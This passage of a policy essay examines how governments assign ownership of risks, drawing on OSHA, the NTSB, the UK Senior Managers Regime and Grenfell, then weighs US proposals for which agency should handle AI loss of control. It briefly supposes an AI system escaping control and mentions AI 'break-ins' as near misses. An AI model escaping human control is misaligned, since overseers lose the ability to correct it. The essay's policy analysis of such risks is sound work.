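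In 2010 a killer whale at SeaWorld in Florida killed a trainer, Dawn Brancheau. OSHA had no rule about killer whales, but it used the general duty clause to penalise the company, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2014 by two votes to one. SeaWorld's own safety precautions and reports of earlier incidents were part of the evidence that it had recognised the hazard. The clause suits familiar dangers in unusual places better than dangers that have never caused harm. OSHA acted after a death, and if no whale had ever hurt anyone, a company could have argued more convincingly that nobody recognised the hazard.

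Another agency can also displace the residual owner. The 1970 law does not apply where another federal agency exercises its own authority over working conditions. In 1975 the FAA claimed authority over the safety of aircraft crews, and OSHA did not regulate aircraft cabins for decades, although the FAA wrote few rules about ordinary workplace hazards there. In 2013 the FAA finally let OSHA enforce some of its own standards for cabin crew, including those on noise and on contact with blood. A law that makes one body responsible for everything left over therefore needs to let that body withdraw only where another agency does the work, not where it merely claims authority.

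### Deadlines and petitions

A legislature can also set a date by which an agency must act and let outsiders sue if it doesn't. This exposes the agency to more blame for inaction, because a judge can rule that it broke the law even if no disaster has happened. It can also make owning a risk less of a burden for the agency, since a director facing a court order has a better argument for more staff.

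Agencies often miss statutory deadlines. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute reported in 1985 that the EPA had met only 14 per cent of its deadlines. Legislators may have set some that were impossible to meet, since they can claim credit for an early date and later blame the agency for missing it.

Courts usually defer to an agency that refuses a petition, but not under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The Act lets anyone petition the EPA to restrict a chemical and gives the agency 90 days to answer. If the agency refuses or doesn't answer, the petitioners can go to court, where a judge considers the evidence afresh.

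Campaign groups used this law in November 2016 to challenge the fluoride that many American towns add to drinking water. The EPA refused the petition within the 90-day deadline. In September 2024, after two trials, a federal judge found an unreasonable risk that fluoride at the recommended level lowers children's intelligence. He ordered the EPA to respond but let it choose how, and the agency appealed. The ruling came nearly eight years after the petition, even though the law was designed to force an answer. Many dentists and health officials dispute the judge's view of the evidence.

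Lawsuits can also set an agency's priorities. In November 2000 the US Fish and Wildlife Service said it would stop adding most new species to the endangered list for a year because court-ordered work on the habitats of species already listed had used up its budget. If residents could sue over the battery barge but not over chemical tankers, the Office might neglect the tankers even if they were more dangerous.

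### Investigators who can demand a reply

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It cannot write rules or impose fines. It sends safety recommendations to regulators and companies, and the Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether it will carry out each recommendation and, if not, why.

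The replies are public, so if a regulator rejects a recommendation and the same kind of accident happens again, reporters can quote its reasons. An agency that accepts a recommendation also gets a little credit, because the board records that it acted. The board has less reason than a regulator to play down a danger, since it never approved the aircraft. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely.

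The board counts more than 80 per cent of its recommendations as adopted. In that figure, a change to a checklist counts the same as an expensive redesign, and some of the expensive ones have taken decades. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board began to press for automatic systems that stop a train when its driver misses a signal. Congress made these systems compulsory on many lines in 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people. Railways finished installing them in December 2020. The board estimates that the systems could have prevented more than 150 accidents in those 51 years.

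An investigator needs incidents to study, so for a danger that has never materialised it would have to rely on near misses, which in AI could include the break-ins of 2026.

In 2022 the United States set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a computer security body modelled on the transport board. Two years later it reported that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email accounts. But the board was created by presidential order and could not compel anyone to give evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. A president can't abolish the transport board this way because Congress created it.

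### Could the Senior Managers Regime work for public agencies?

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Few had been personally answerable for anything specific. The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, is meant to prevent this.

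A bank must get a regulator's approval before it appoints a senior manager. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank must keep a map showing how the statements fit together without gaps. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area, provided they show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many people out. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to supervise the supplier properly. If his responsibility had been less clearly defined, he might have said that the board had approved the move and the supplier had promised it was ready.

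The Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2020, and about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. Firms may have been reluctant to tell their regulator anything else, and the survey couldn't show whether banks had become less likely to fail. Regulators have penalised few individuals under the regime. In July 2025 the government proposed making it less burdensome.

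A government could copy the map fairly easily. The Cabinet Office could ask the five bodies with some power over the barge to state in writing who handles its permit, cooling system, smoke and moorings, and publish the answers. If none of the five claimed the cooling system, residents would learn of the gap before a fire.

The rest of the regime is harder to apply to government. A bank's board can list everything the bank does because it controls the bank, but a government must also deal with dangers it hasn't created or noticed. Its map of responsibilities would need a body to take any danger not assigned to anyone else, and somebody to enforce it. Banks have a separate regulator, but the ministers judging a director's performance might be the same ones who refused her the money she asked for.

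Britain already has a partial answer in its rules for public spending. The most senior official in each department answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money. If a minister insists on spending that the official considers poor value, the official can ask for a written direction, and the minister then takes responsibility. A similar rule for safety would let the director say that she can't oversee the barge without a battery engineer. The minister would have to pay for one or sign a refusal. The director would then have less to lose by taking responsibility for the risk, which the lead-department list doesn't achieve.

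### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of council flats in London, and killed 72 people. The building's new cladding contained plastic that burned fiercely. The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, published its final report in September 2024.

The inquiry found that too many bodies shared responsibility for building safety. The housing department wrote the building regulations and guidance, the Home Office was responsible for the fire services, and the business department dealt with construction products. Building work was checked by councils and by private companies that depended on builders for business. Trading standards officers policed the sale of materials, while commercial organisations tested and certified them. The inquiry wanted the government to put most of these functions under one construction regulator,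 answering to one minister.

Fragmentation explains only part of the Grenfell disaster, because the housing department clearly owned the guidance on fire safety. A test done for the department in 2001 showed that cladding of this type could burn violently, but the department neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London block, killed six people, and in 2013 the coroner recommended that the department review the guidance. The minister had to reply, and he promised a new edition by 2017, but the department hadn't finished it when Grenfell burned. The inquiry found that the government's enthusiasm for cutting regulation had dominated the department's thinking.

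Naming an individual had not helped either. Much of the work on the guidance had fallen to one official, Brian Martin, who told the inquiry that he had become "the single point of failure in the department". He had the task and some of the expertise, but he was fairly junior and ministers wanted fewer rules. The inquiry criticised both him and the department, which had given him so much responsibility with too little supervision.

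The government accepted the idea of a single regulator in February 2025 but would not let it test and certify products, because the regulator would then have to police its own work. Responsibility for fire safety moved to the housing department that April. In December the government published plans for the single regulator, and in January 2026 the existing Building Safety Regulator left the Health and Safety Executive to become a separate body. More than eight years after the fire, the government was still consulting on how the combined regulator should work.

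### Proposals for AI

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, proposed making AI the seventeenth sector of American "critical infrastructure", the government's label for essential services such as energy and water. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the sector would include the most advanced models, data centres and chips. CISA would lead on cyber threats to it. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, chose CISA because it already manages eight sectors and is used to working across government.

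The label would give AI companies access to federal help, often free, including threat intelligence and support after an attack. It would mainly protect the companies from attackers. The proposal lists "evaluation and alignment systems" among the things to protect, but helping a company keep hackers out of its testing software is different from deciding whether its model is safe to run. CISA would be more clearly responsible for risks to AI than for the risk of an AI system escaping.

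Being the lead for a sector also gives an agency little power over companies. The EPA is the lead agency for water, and in March 2023 it told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections. Several states and water industry groups sued, and the EPA withdrew the instruction that October.

Johnson quotes Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, who expects the most advanced models to count as critical infrastructure eventually, perhaps within an existing sector. Hayden also predicts that agencies will fight over who leads on AI security. If he is right, agencies do want this part of the work, as the earlier argument about misuse suggests.

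In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) planned for loss of control as well as for stolen models and biological weapons. They recommended an emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. They also recommended regular drills, auditors inside AI companies and a hotline with trained staff. In their loss-of-control scenario, worried employees at an AI company don't know whom in government to contact. They called for clearer responsibilities among agencies but left some undecided, such as whether the AI Safety Institute or CISA should interview AI developers.

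Two Senate bills proposed making a specific federal department responsible for severe AI risks. Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the first in December 2024. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to guard against AI's use in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, but it expired with that Congress. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the second in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to test the most advanced models and collect evidence on loss of control. Developers that refused to take part could not release their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

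The table judges the three proposals that could cover loss of control at least in part.

| Proposed owner | Power over developers | Money | Expertise | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, as lead for an AI sector | Mostly voluntary | Has a budget, but lost about a third of its staff in 2025 | Strong on cyber attacks, weaker on how models behave | To support and coordinate the sector |
| A new emergency unit | Would work through other departments | Would need new funds | Would have to recruit it | To forecast, coordinate and warn |
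| Energy Department, under the 2025 bill | Could demand information and block companies that refuse | Would depend on Congress | Strong on computing and nuclear weapons | To test models and report to Congress |

The Energy Department fares best of the three because the bill gives it a definite task and a way to make companies cooperate. A company that took part could still release a model that did badly in the tests, unless Congress passed another law. None of the three would have both the power to stop a dangerous training run and a duty to use it.

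The Commerce Department's AI centre is another obvious candidate, since it already tests models and employs specialists in loss of control. But Capacity's *global ai leadership shakeup* reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned three months after his appointment. A law could give the post a fixed term and the centre a protected budget. The American pandemic office shows that a statute alone is not enough, because a president can leave such an office unstaffed.

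### When naming an owner backfires

A named owner who has no power to reduce the risk is a scapegoat. Suppose the legislature makes the director of the Harbour Safety Office responsible for the barge but gives her no battery engineer and no right to inspect the cooling system. She can't make a fire less likely, so the law only shifts the blame to her. It may even make a fire more likely, because the minister can now blame her and feel less pressure to act. The power to ask for a written refusal would help her, since she could show what she had requested and who had refused.

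Naming one owner can also lead other agencies to withdraw. The volunteer's dilemma suggests that this is often harmless, because having one agency that must act is better than having five that might. It is harmful when the owner can't do the job alone. The health department could plan for hospitals in a pandemic, but only other departments could plan for closed schools and borders. To prevent this, the British list states that a lead department does not take sole responsibility, and requires it to identify the others and make their roles clear. The government promised to publish minimum expectations of lead departments by the end of 2025, according to its progress report to the UK Government's Covid-19 inquiry. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office promised a refreshed version for the autumn.

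Fear of blame can also make a named owner too cautious, as critics say has happened at the FDA. Since October 2023, developers in England have needed the Building Safety Regulator's approval before they start work on a high-rise block of flats. The regulator is supposed to decide on new buildings within 12 weeks, but in 2025, when London was already short of homes, decisions often took more than eight months.

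Fear of blame contributed to the delays, but so did the regulator's shortage of specialists and the incomplete plans that many developers sent in. In response, the government hired more staff and created a team to handle applications for new buildings. The regulator also began to publish how long its decisions took, so people waiting for homes could blame it for delays as well.
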